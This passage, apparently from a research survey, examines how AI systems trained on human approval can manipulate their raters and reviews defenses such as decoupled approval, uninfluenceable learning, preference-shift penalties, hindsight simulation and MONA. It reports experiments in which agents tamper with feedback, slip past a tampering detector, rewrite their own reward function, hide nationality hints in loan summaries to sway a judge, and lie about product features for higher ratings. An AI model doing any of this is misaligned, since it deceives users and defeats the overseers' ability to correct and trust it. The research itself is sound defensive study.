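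$$V_\theta(\pi)\geq V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta,$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

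A similar idea appears in the ethics of nudging. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by her own later judgement. Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and suggests requiring her approval both before and after the nudge.

*Constructive Alignment* criticizes the unambiguously desirable objective as too cautious, because doing nothing always passes the test and will often be the only policy that does. Under this objective, the system would indeed leave Bob, Derek and Diana alone. Such caution is a serious fault in a personal trainer, but it matters less with a paid rater, because she isn't hired to have the chatbot improve her tastes.

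### Four tests of manipulation

Another approach is to define illegitimate influence and forbid only that. Carroll, Chan and colleagues examine incentive, intent, covertness and harm as possible elements of manipulation.

An incentive to influence people isn't enough to define manipulation, because the maths program has one and is harmless. A language model can also manipulate people without such an incentive, by imitating manipulative characters in the novels it learned from.

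Intent would separate accidents from systematic patterns. Carroll, Chan and colleagues consider a system to have intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it is conscious. One possible test is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. The question matters legally because the EU AI Act's ban concerns techniques used "purposefully", as Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) discuss in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could instead look to the designers' intentions, the product's purpose or foreseeable harm, as they do in negligence cases. Foreseeable harm seems the most useful of these for systems trained on approval, because training can select for flattery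 without anybody planning it.

Covertness is central to many definitions of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows but doesn't agree. It is harder to say what she has to know for the influence not to be covert. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulated therapy clients read everything the chatbot said to encourage their habits, but they didn't know that training had selected those words because they won approval. Openness also may not be enough to make influence legitimate. In the shopping experiment, most participants chose a sponsored product when the chatbot promoted it, despite labels and a warning. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in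 *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, accept that people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works.

To judge the last ingredient, harm, we have to compare the outcome with what would otherwise have happened and decide which is better. If a country registers people as organ donors unless they opt out, many more are registered, largely because people rarely change a default. Some call this beneficial manipulation, while others think bypassing people's deliberation is itself a harm.

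People can manipulate others with true statements, so a ban on lying would not solve the problem. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you from flying and tells you about real, recent plane crashes.

### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin argue that no analysis of causes can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because whether a change is welcome depends on what the person thinks of it. They therefore want recommenders to learn people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone might enjoy a film but wish she didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so a recommender that gradually gave him a taste for them would benefit him.

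They propose that a recommender ask for consent before it changes someone, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show a user what it has inferred about her, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let her say whether that is right. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. The answers may conflict with the platform's interests, since it earns money from time that users would rather spend elsewhere.

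Consent in advance also requires the system to predict how its recommendations will change a person, which researchers can barely measure even afterwards. Ashton and Franklin point out that a recommender could first change someone's meta-preferences and then change her preferences with her full consent. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but don't know how hard it would be to change them.

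A right to withdraw consent would help some people more than others. Derek could ask his assistant to encourage him to write poetry for a few months, then tell it to stop once he hated it. Bob would never use that right, because the change that harms him also removes his objection to it. Changes like Bob's need stronger safeguards beforehand.

### Limits on how preferences develop

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will shape preferences and proposes limits on how they do it. A system should seek the person's well-being, but only through policies that meet five conditions:

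- They don't create too much conflict between her short-term wants and her longer-term commitments.
- Looking back at the end, she doesn't strongly reject what happened.
- They keep her preferences within a set distance of where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- They don't make her factual beliefs less accurate, where her preferences depend on those beliefs.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, they keep her options open.

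The condition about factual beliefs can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the scores alone could not, because conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate and exercise doesn't have that effect on Diana's. The condition about looking back would not protect Bob, since he approves of the change once it has happened.

The third condition is harder to apply. The paper describes it as limiting both the total amount and the speed of change, and writes it as

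$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t)\leq B,\qquad \Delta_\theta(t)\leq\delta_{\max},$$

where $\Delta_\theta(t)$ is the distance at time $t$ between her expected preferences under the system and under the baseline. As written, the second formula limits how far she may be from the baseline at any moment, rather than how fast she gets there. The first counts a lasting change again at every step. If $B$ is 10, a pupil who permanently likes maths 0.1 units more than she otherwise would uses up the allowance in 100 steps. The formulas would need changing to permit the lasting improvements that the paper wants to allow.

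Someone must also choose the baseline, which for an educational system might be a human tutor rather than no help. The paper acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable for people whose current path involves addiction or violence. It sets no values for the limits and reports no experiments, so it provides a framework for stating these choices openly but not a method that a developer could use today.

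Limits on change can also do harm if they hold people to their old values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant learns its user's values and pulls her toward its picture of them, while circumstances change and she tries to adapt. If circumstances change at a steady speed $v$, their equations imply that she ends up behind by

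$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $w$ is how quickly she learns from experience, $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull and $\lambda$ is how quickly it updates its picture of her. With $\alpha$ at 0.8 and $\lambda$ at 0.1, she lags nine times as far behind as she would without the assistant. It has no values of its own to promote and holds her back only by reflecting her past. In the model she also goes on trusting it, because trust depends on how well the assistant matches her, not on how well either of them fits the world.

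The researchers suggest weakening the pull when a user's preferences no longer fit her circumstances. But they assume that adapting is good, and acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish healthy change from harmful change. If a society were abandoning human rights, an assistant that kept people attached to their old values might protect those rights. The researchers also assume the pull exists rather than measuring it in real users.

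### Helping people without a theory

Carroll and colleagues find fault with all eight objectives but are still cautiously optimistic. They observe that people generally help each other acceptably without a theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change. People also live with impossibility results in other areas, such as how to combine the preferences of a group.

This is a good reply to anyone who would forbid AI assistants until philosophers agree on which influences are legitimate, but it is less reassuring about systems that learn from approval. A teacher usually gains little from changing what her pupils approve of, and her pupils also hear from parents, friends and other teachers who want different things for them. Teachers and therapists also work under professional rules and can lose their jobs for breaking them, so society does not rely on good sense alone.

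Scale weakens the comparison further. Anthropic's researchers found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations with Claude. At that rate, a therapist with 1,000 sessions a year would average less than one such session a year. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 such conversations a day, and many might push people in similar directions. Human advisers may well do worse per conversation, but their mistakes are more varied. In a model by Tomašev and colleagues, values set by a developer pull separate communities toward the same outlook, even when the communities hardly influence each other.

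One advantage of a single system over thousands of human advisers is that its developer can test it on many cases and change it for everyone at once. Doing this requires correctors whose standards the system hasn't changed. The correctors' work also makes it easier to judge whether an influence on them is legitimate than it is for Derek or Diana. An explanation that helps an auditor predict what a system will do has improved her judgement, even if it changes her mind. If it makes her more willing to approve but no better at predicting, the developer has reason to discount her approval.

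## Can feedback be collected so that influencing it does not pay?

If a system's score never rises when it influences the people who judge it, training gives it no incentive to influence them, however capable it becomes. Several researchers, many of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, have tried to design training this way. Their designs leave people as easy to persuade as before but change which judgements count toward the score, so that the system gains nothing from persuading anyone.

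### Doing one thing and asking about another

Uesato and colleagues call their design decoupled approval. A person scores how good an action is overall, allowing for what it will lead to, so the system only has to find the action with the highest approval at each step. One round of training goes like this:

1. The system draws an action at random from its current policy and carries it out.
2. It draws a second action from the same policy, independently of the first.
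3. The person scores the second action.
4. Training makes the second action more or less likely according to that score, and ignores the first.

Suppose an assistant can either work honestly, which deserves an approval score of 1, or tamper with its feedback, which deserves 0. Tampering adds 10 to any score the person gives afterwards. The table shows the score the system receives in each case.

| Action taken | Asked about honest work | Asked about tampering |
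|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |

In ordinary training, feedback is always about the action the system has just taken. Honest work then scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so the system learns to tamper. With decoupling, the system can take either action and receive feedback about either one, so all four combinations occur. If the system tampers half the time, feedback about honest work averages 6 and feedback about tampering averages 5. Honest work keeps its lead of 1 because the bonus from tampering is equally likely to be added to either score.

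A simpler way to get this result would be to have the person score every proposed action before the system carries it out, when the action can't yet have affected her. But then the system would have to wait for her at every step, whereas decoupling lets her answer later.

The general proof is short. Let $a$ be the action taken and $k$ the action the person scores. Her true approval of $k$ is $\delta(k)$, and $c_a$ is whatever the action taken adds to her score. A standard training method, the policy gradient, multiplies the score by $\nabla\log\pi(k)$, the change in the policy $\pi$ that makes $k$ more likely. The average update is

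$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c_a)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_a]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big].$$

The last term splits into a product because the system draws $a$ and $k$ independently. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to one, so any change that raises some must lower others. On average, then, the system learns exactly what it would have learned from honest scores.

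The guarantee holds only on average. A question about tampering that happens to follow an act of tampering still scores 10, and such cases take many rounds to cancel out. When Uesato and colleagues adapted the idea to Q-learning, they also had to correct for how often the system asks about each action. In one of their examples, leaving out this correction led the system to tamper even though the feedback was the same.

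### A score that the system can push around

In most simulators, nothing in the simulated world can alter the channel that carries the reward to the learner. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator without this protection. The simulator stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks in a three-dimensional room, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block falsifies the next score, while moving the other falsifies every score from then on. Kumar and colleagues intend the blocks to stand for people. In their comparison with a personal assistant, pushing a block corresponds to changing the user's preferences or her reports of them, for example by getting her addicted to games.

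Uesato and colleagues tested several training methods there. The agent had to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then stand on a sensor that opens a door and take a large apple worth 10. The table shows how often the agent tampered and how well it did the task. The two approval rows are for the policy-gradient version.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
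| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent trained with decoupled approval tampered at the same rate as an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering, which presumably just bumped into the blocks by accident occasionally. But most of the improvement over ordinary training came from scoring each action separately. An agent that learned from approval of its own actions did not seek out the blocks, though it threw one if it came across it on the way to an apple. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. It helped less with Q-learning, where it reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

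The row with the penalty is a small example of continual correction going wrong. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent it had not been trained on. But when the researchers trained a new agent against the detector, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

No people took part. The approval came from a neural network that had learned the task with access to the true rewards, and each agent trained for about 100 million steps. Human approval would be scarcer and less accurate. It would also be harder to give than ordinary feedback, because the person would have to imagine the results of an action that the system didn't take.

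### When the person comes to like the behaviour itself

The proof depends on the assumption that tampering raises the score of every question by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise approval of themselves in particular.

Suppose that the assistant flatters its user instead of tampering with a number. She initially rates honest advice 1 and flattery 0, but after being flattered she rates flattery 10 and still rates honest advice 1. If the system flatters in a share $p$ of cases, her ratings average 1 when she is asked about honest advice and $10p$ when she is asked about flattery. Decoupling therefore protects her only while the system flatters less than 10% of the time. Above that, training makes flattery even more common. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker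 guarantee may hold when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at every step, which is consistent with this example. The protection is weaker if the effect of flattery lasts, because $p$ is then the share of questions that go to a user who has already changed. That share could become high over a few months even if the system rarely flatters.

Decoupling would therefore help with only some of the changeable judges described earlier. It would help with the person who marks everything 20 points more generously after the system influences her, because she still prefers being left alone by as much as before. It would not help with Bob, because exposure to conspiracy theories makes him approve of what the system did to him.

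Feedback on language is harder to decouple than feedback in REALab, where asking about a block-pushing action moves no blocks. A rater can judge an unsent reply only by reading it, and a persuasive reply may persuade her as she reads. Paid raters who compare drafts that no user will receive already give partly decoupled feedback, because the chatbot's conversations with its users can't influence the raters. The drafts themselves still can, which is how Wen and colleagues' raters went wrong.

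With decoupling, a company that relies on thumbs-up ratings would also lose their main advantage, which is that users rate the answer they received because they have just used it. A decoupled system would have to ask users about a different answer, and most would probably not bother to rate it.

### Asking what people would have said

Another approach is to make the goal something the system can discover but not alter. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with instructions in an envelope. If a system must pursue whatever goal someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can learn the goal but not change it. If it must pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the instructions itself. In a third version, it must pursue the goal that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had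 switched the system on. It can still write its own instructions, but this does not change its goal.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the system's beliefs about its goal $R$, after a history $h$ of actions and observations, always have the form

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h),$$

where each $\mu$ is a way the world might be. What the system does can affect the second factor, its evidence about which world it is in. It can't affect the first, which fixes the right goal for each world.

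They also define a weaker condition, under which the system can't shift the goal on average, and show that it isn't enough. For example, suppose a coin toss decides which colour a chess program plays, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the program can change its goal to making its opponent win. White and Black are still equally likely to be the side it should help, so the goal hasn't shifted on average. But the program does better by making the change, because losing on purpose is easy.

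The experiments use a robot on a small grid that can become a banker, for 10 points, or a doctor, for 1. Each move costs 0.1 points. The robot's goal is whichever career a parent tells it to pursue, and until it asks, each career counts for half its points. In one test both parents would say "doctor", and the robot knows this. An ordinary learner never asks, because the answer would lower its score. It becomes a banker and scores 4.9 points, although by its parents' standard it has earned −0.1. Another learner pursues the answer it would have got under a fixed default plan, which is to go and ask the mother. It becomes a doctor at once and earns 0.9.

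That result assumes the designers have already decided whose answer is right. When the parents disagree, the mother's answer counts only because the default plan is to ask her.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) describe two ways to build a learner that gains nothing by influencing its feedback. In the first, the system treats feedback as evidence about a fixed intended goal. If it gives little weight to praise from a flattered user, it gains nothing by flattering her. But designers have to specify how reliable each kind of feedback is, including feedback the system has tampered with. The system can't learn this from data because nobody observes the intended goal directly. In the second, counterfactual approach, the system predicts the feedback people would have given if it had followed a safe, fixed policy, and pursues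 the goal that feedback implies. Designers then need a policy that hardly affects people and a causal model good enough to predict what people would say under it.

Both methods can take a lot of computing. Neither removes the incentive to learn more about the goal, which is usually welcome but could in principle lead a system to interrogate its user by force. The most important drawback here is that a counterfactual learner, in screening out the effects of manipulation, may also ignore real corrections that people would not have made under the safe policy. Many corrections are like this, because people make them after watching the system fail. Users complained about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 because they had experienced it. With a more reserved model, they might never have thought to object, and a learner that follows their hypothetical feedback would have to infer the objection from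 what they said about other things.

Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be one the system can rig, so an uninfluenceable process needs careful specification in advance. That is a serious problem for continual correction, which was supposed to make such care unnecessary. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which people can still replace the learning process, but the system plans as if they never will. It then has nothing to gain by preventing or provoking a replacement.

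### Leaving out the gains that pass through a person

A recommender may affect people in acceptable ways, such as by earning their loyalty with a good service. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) want to remove only the incentive to use particular parts of the world as a means to a higher score. They call a part, such as political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating it.

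In their illustration, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and collects the 10 points.

Farquhar and colleagues instead score each action as if the delicate part of the world had developed the way it would have under some default action. If $U$ is the total reward, $a$ the action, $\bar a$ the default action and $Z$ the delicate part, training replaces

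$$U(a, Z_a)\quad\text{with}\quad U(a, Z_{\bar a}).$$

When the person's position is treated as the delicate part, the score is calculated as if the person were still on the path, whatever the agent does. Under that assumption barging doesn't open the short cut, so the agent takes the long way for 1 point. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to where the person actually is. It doesn't help the person get out, because the reward doesn't include that. In this toy world the designers could simply have penalized barging, but the method is meant for cases like political beliefs, where nobody can write down the right penalty.

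Farquhar and colleagues then applied it to the simulated news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as the delicate part. Interests drifted more slowly, recommendations stayed about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. But interests still drifted, because even random recommendations change them somewhat in this simulation. Removing the incentive to change people doesn't stop a system from changing them as a side effect. The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate part is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely harm it much. They expect stability to be hard to prove, but suggest that political preferences might have it because rival influences already push on them from many sides.

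The designers also need a map of what causes what, a way to observe the delicate part, and a simulation or strong assumptions, because experiments alone can separate the two kinds of gain only for effects one step ahead. And they have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision.

It isn't obvious which of a chatbot's effects on its raters the designers should exclude when they calculate its reward. A rater approves of a clear explanation because it has changed what she believes, and she may approve of a misleading one for the same reason. If the designers hold all her beliefs fixed from before she read the answer, the chatbot gets no credit for teaching her anything. They would have to hold her standards fixed and let her beliefs about the subject change, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the two separately.

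### Charging for changed preferences

The designs described so far remove a reward for influence. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) add a penalty, which can also discourage side effects. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender before its release. They compare these predictions with users' initial preferences and with the preferences users would have developed if shown items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. They consider both reference points fairly safe.

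If $r_t(u)$ is how well the item chosen at time $t$ suits preferences $u$, the recommender maximizes the sum over time of

$$r_t(u_t)+\nu_1\,r_t(u_0)+\nu_2\,r_t(u_t^{\text{nat}}),$$

where $u_t$ are the user's actual preferences at that time, $u_0$ her initial ones and $u_t^{\text{nat}}$ her natural ones. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the price of leaving the reference points. Converting someone to a new taste raises only the first term, and it lowers the others if the person she was, or would have become, would have disliked the items.

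Carroll and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated users, with equal weights on the three terms. They built the simulation so that users with certain tastes choose more predictably, which gives a recommender an incentive to move users toward those tastes.

| Recommender | Fit to current preferences | Fit to initial preferences | Fit to natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
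| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender drove most users to one narrow taste, and what it showed them had slightly negative value by their original standards. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement (first column) by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

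These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. In practice a company would have only the model it had learned from its records, and that model overestimated the manipulative recommender's fit to natural preferences, at 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. The model still ranked the penalized recommender higher, so the company could have used it to choose between the two, but would not have seen how bad the manipulative one was.

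The method also needs an assumption about how preferences produce choices, because nobody observes preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues found that the method tolerated some error in that assumption, but such errors may do more harm with real users. An earlier recommender may also have already shaped users' "initial" preferences, as one partly shaped which accounts people followed on X. Because the method does not require anyone to say which changes are good, it also penalizes changes that people would welcome, such as a growing taste for difficult music.

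### Trying the designs on language models

The experiments in these papers used game-playing agents and simulated recommenders. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) recommended three methods from Everitt and colleagues for keeping language models from manipulating the people who give them feedback. It also noted that nobody had yet studied how to measure or reduce manipulation by language models.

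A related experiment from 2025 shows how such a scheme can fail with text. *MONA* gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that is now well behind the best, a two-step task with invented loan applications. The model first rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, so hinting at it in the rewrite would help the model decide correctly.

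To score the first step, the researchers tried a method they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. A frozen copy of the model, which training could not change, made the loan decision from the rewritten text, and the result of that decision became the score for the rewriting. The model being trained could no longer cooperate with its own later self, but it learned to cooperate with the frozen copy by describing applicants more warmly or coldly according to their nationality. The copy based its decisions on that tone. When the researchers switched the nationality on an application and changed nothing else, the decisions got much worse, which showed that they depended on nationality.

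This experiment didn't test decoupled approval itself, because the score came from the consequences of the text the model had just written. In the design by Uesato and colleagues, the score concerns an action the system didn't take. The experiment does show that freezing the judge isn't enough if the judge still reads what the system writes. The frozen copy's standards never changed, and nobody had trained it to look for hints in the tone of a summary. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer beforehand, not on how it turns out.

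A model may try to influence feedback even when it gains nothing by doing so, because it may have learned the behaviour elsewhere. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in a new task, though no one had trained them to do that. This happened in less than 1% of attempts, and such a curriculum may never arise naturally, according to the review. But retraining the models on tasks without gaming did not eliminate the behaviour. A developer who adopts one of these designs would do better to use it from the start of reinforcement learning than to add it after the model has learned that tampering is rewarded.

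## Does it help to judge later, or to train systems that look less far ahead?

A customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a conversation hasn't yet used the product. Her rating depends partly on how well she expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot has just shaped that expectation. If the chatbot tells her that a television has a feature it lacks, she may leave happy and give the chatbot a high rating.

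Researchers have proposed two opposite remedies. One is to delay the rating until the person has seen what happened. The other is to train the system on one step at a time, so that it gains nothing by arranging good ratings for later.

### Rating the television after buying it

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call the first remedy reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Exposing real people to the results of bad advice would be slow and ethically doubtful, so a language model simulates the results:

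1. A simulated customer, who has one firm requirement, asks the chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see their features.
2. She buys one product or leaves with nothing.
3. The simulator tells her what happened, for instance whether her purchase meets the requirement.
4. After doing this with two versions of the service, she says which she prefers.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of advice she preferred.

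The researchers compared this with training on immediate feedback, which leaves out the third step. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution, which gives a very sharp picture. Options A and C both had it, and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but the chatbot's information didn't specify its resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told her that B had 8K resolution, so she bought it. The one trained with hindsight recommended C.

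The researchers also scored each purchase by a measure that doesn't depend on the customer's opinion. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable product scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so C scores 1 and A about 0.77. The table shows the averages for one small model, Llama-2-7B.

| Training | Simulated customers' rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
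|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with a larger model as simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the first chatbot were almost always delighted, though on average they would have been better off buying nothing. Judging the advice in hindsight made it modestly useful. In some cases, none of the three products was suitable.

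The researchers then tested two chatbots on 200 people, one trained on immediate feedback and the other trained with hindsight. Participants shopped for a product that met an assigned requirement, and rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met it. The immediate ratings were almost equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first chatbot and 3.69 for the second. After people learned the outcome, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

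This is good evidence that immediate ratings can hide bad advice. But nobody spent their own money, the chatbots' answers were written in advance, and a language model had supplied the training feedback. The task also had an unusually clear outcome.

### How good must the simulator be?

Liang and colleagues argue that the method can work even with an inaccurate simulator. The chatbot can inflate a customer's prediction of the outcome, but it can't inflate the prediction of a simulator that isn't given the conversation. The results with the chatbot's own model as the simulator support their argument.

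They also prove a result about how far ahead the simulation must run. Suppose each later step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and the reward at each step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. If the simulation stops after $N$ steps, the measured difference between two chatbots is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. It covers only the error from stopping early, not mistakes in the simulation, and it assumes the person's preferences stay the same.

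A chatbot could still exploit a simulator's mistakes without talking to it, which would make the simulator another flawed proxy. For example, if the simulator overestimates how long cheap televisions last, the chatbot can earn better ratings by steering customers toward them.

Simulated customers can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues compared theirs with real people in ten shopping scenarios, and the simulated preference matched the majority's in all ten. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks, found the simulated users too cooperative and uniformly more positive in their feedback. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites similar findings from earlier work. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing one simulated user with another changed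 the same assistant's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points. These studies tested simulated users, not simulated outcomes, and hindsight simulation needs both. Simulated customers who forgive bad advice too easily would report too little regret, so the chatbot would not learn enough from its mistakes.

### What hindsight leaves out

Seeing the result of a choice doesn't show what the alternatives would have been like. In another test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. After buying it, she would find that her dishwasher had adjustable racks and have no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues report this as a failure of the partial hindsight they gave customers, which showed only the result of the purchase. They also tested full hindsight, but real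 customers rarely get that.

Other outcomes take years to appear. A user who follows a chatbot's advice to leave her job may not learn whether the advice was right until after the developer has replaced the chatbot. Simulating the outcome avoids the wait, but simulators are probably least reliable for such distant and personal results.

Developers could instead collect real ratings after days or weeks. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts users to rate a conversation about travel, for example, and to rate it again when it detects a related event such as a booking confirmation. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave second ratings to 71 of 182 recorded conversations. The two ratings differed most on trust and relevance, and most changes in trust were downward. People often revised their views after checking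 other sources or reconsidering their options.

The drop in trust barely reached statistical significance ($p = 0.045$). Since the extension asked about six qualities, one result like that could easily be due to chance. The study shows that the method is practical on a small scale, although most conversations never produced a second rating. The missing ratings may also matter, because a user who has stopped looking for other opinions might never trigger the prompt.

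The problem is more serious when the advice changes the standards the person later judges it by. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, supportive advice made people feel more justified in a quarrel. If the quarrel later ends a friendship, someone who got that advice may see this as proof that her friend was unreasonable, and rate the chatbot even higher. Bob the conspiracy theorist would also approve in hindsight. Waiting lets people find out that an expectation was false, but it also gives a change in their preferences more time to take hold.

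### Training on one step at a time

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) shortens the system's view instead. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed it for agents that take many steps, where an early action can make later ones easier to score. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so the action at step $i$ is trained to maximize

$$r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots$$

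*MONA* replaces this with

$$r^I_i+r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in the long run. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer approves of each step. The overseer must judge from what she expects, without waiting to see what the action leads to.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for valid, correct tests and another for a program that passed them. Ordinary training counts both rewards when it evaluates the tests, so the model learned to write simple tests that almost any program would pass. In a made-up example, thorough tests earn 0.9 now and lead to 0.5 later, while trivial tests earn 0.8 now and lead to 1 later. The trivial tests have the higher total, 1.8 to 1.4. MONA counts only the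 first reward for the first step, so it favors the thorough tests, 0.9 to 0.8. In the experiment, the model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, as measured by the researchers' separate tests.

This depends on the overseer rating thorough tests at least slightly higher. In the podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), host Daniel Filan asks why the model wouldn't write trivial tests anyway, since they are also correct. Lindner, one of the DeepMind researchers, answers that the grader was a language model, which probably rated fuller tests higher even though its instructions covered only validity and correctness. He thinks a human overseer would do the same, because preparations for cheating usually look odd.

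The second experiment used the loan applications described earlier, where nationality revealed the right decision. The applicant's cash flow predicted that decision only 70% of the time, so ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality. For a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses, the model wrote a summary that favorably described her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the model's accuracy, which was about the best possible without using nationality.

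In the third experiment, an agent in a simple grid world earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one box, but the agent could block its view and score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed from the released data that the agent cheated this way in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

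### The price of foresight that people can follow

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good plan if the overseer can't see its merit. The standard example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Many experts thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be excellent. *MONA* says the method would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

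The loss in performance needn't keep the system from exceeding human level. The researchers prove that a perfectly trained MONA system scores at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action is the score the expert would achieve by taking over afterwards. Lindner also points out that he can recognize good research proposals he would never have thought of. Filan suggests measuring the loss by training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur.

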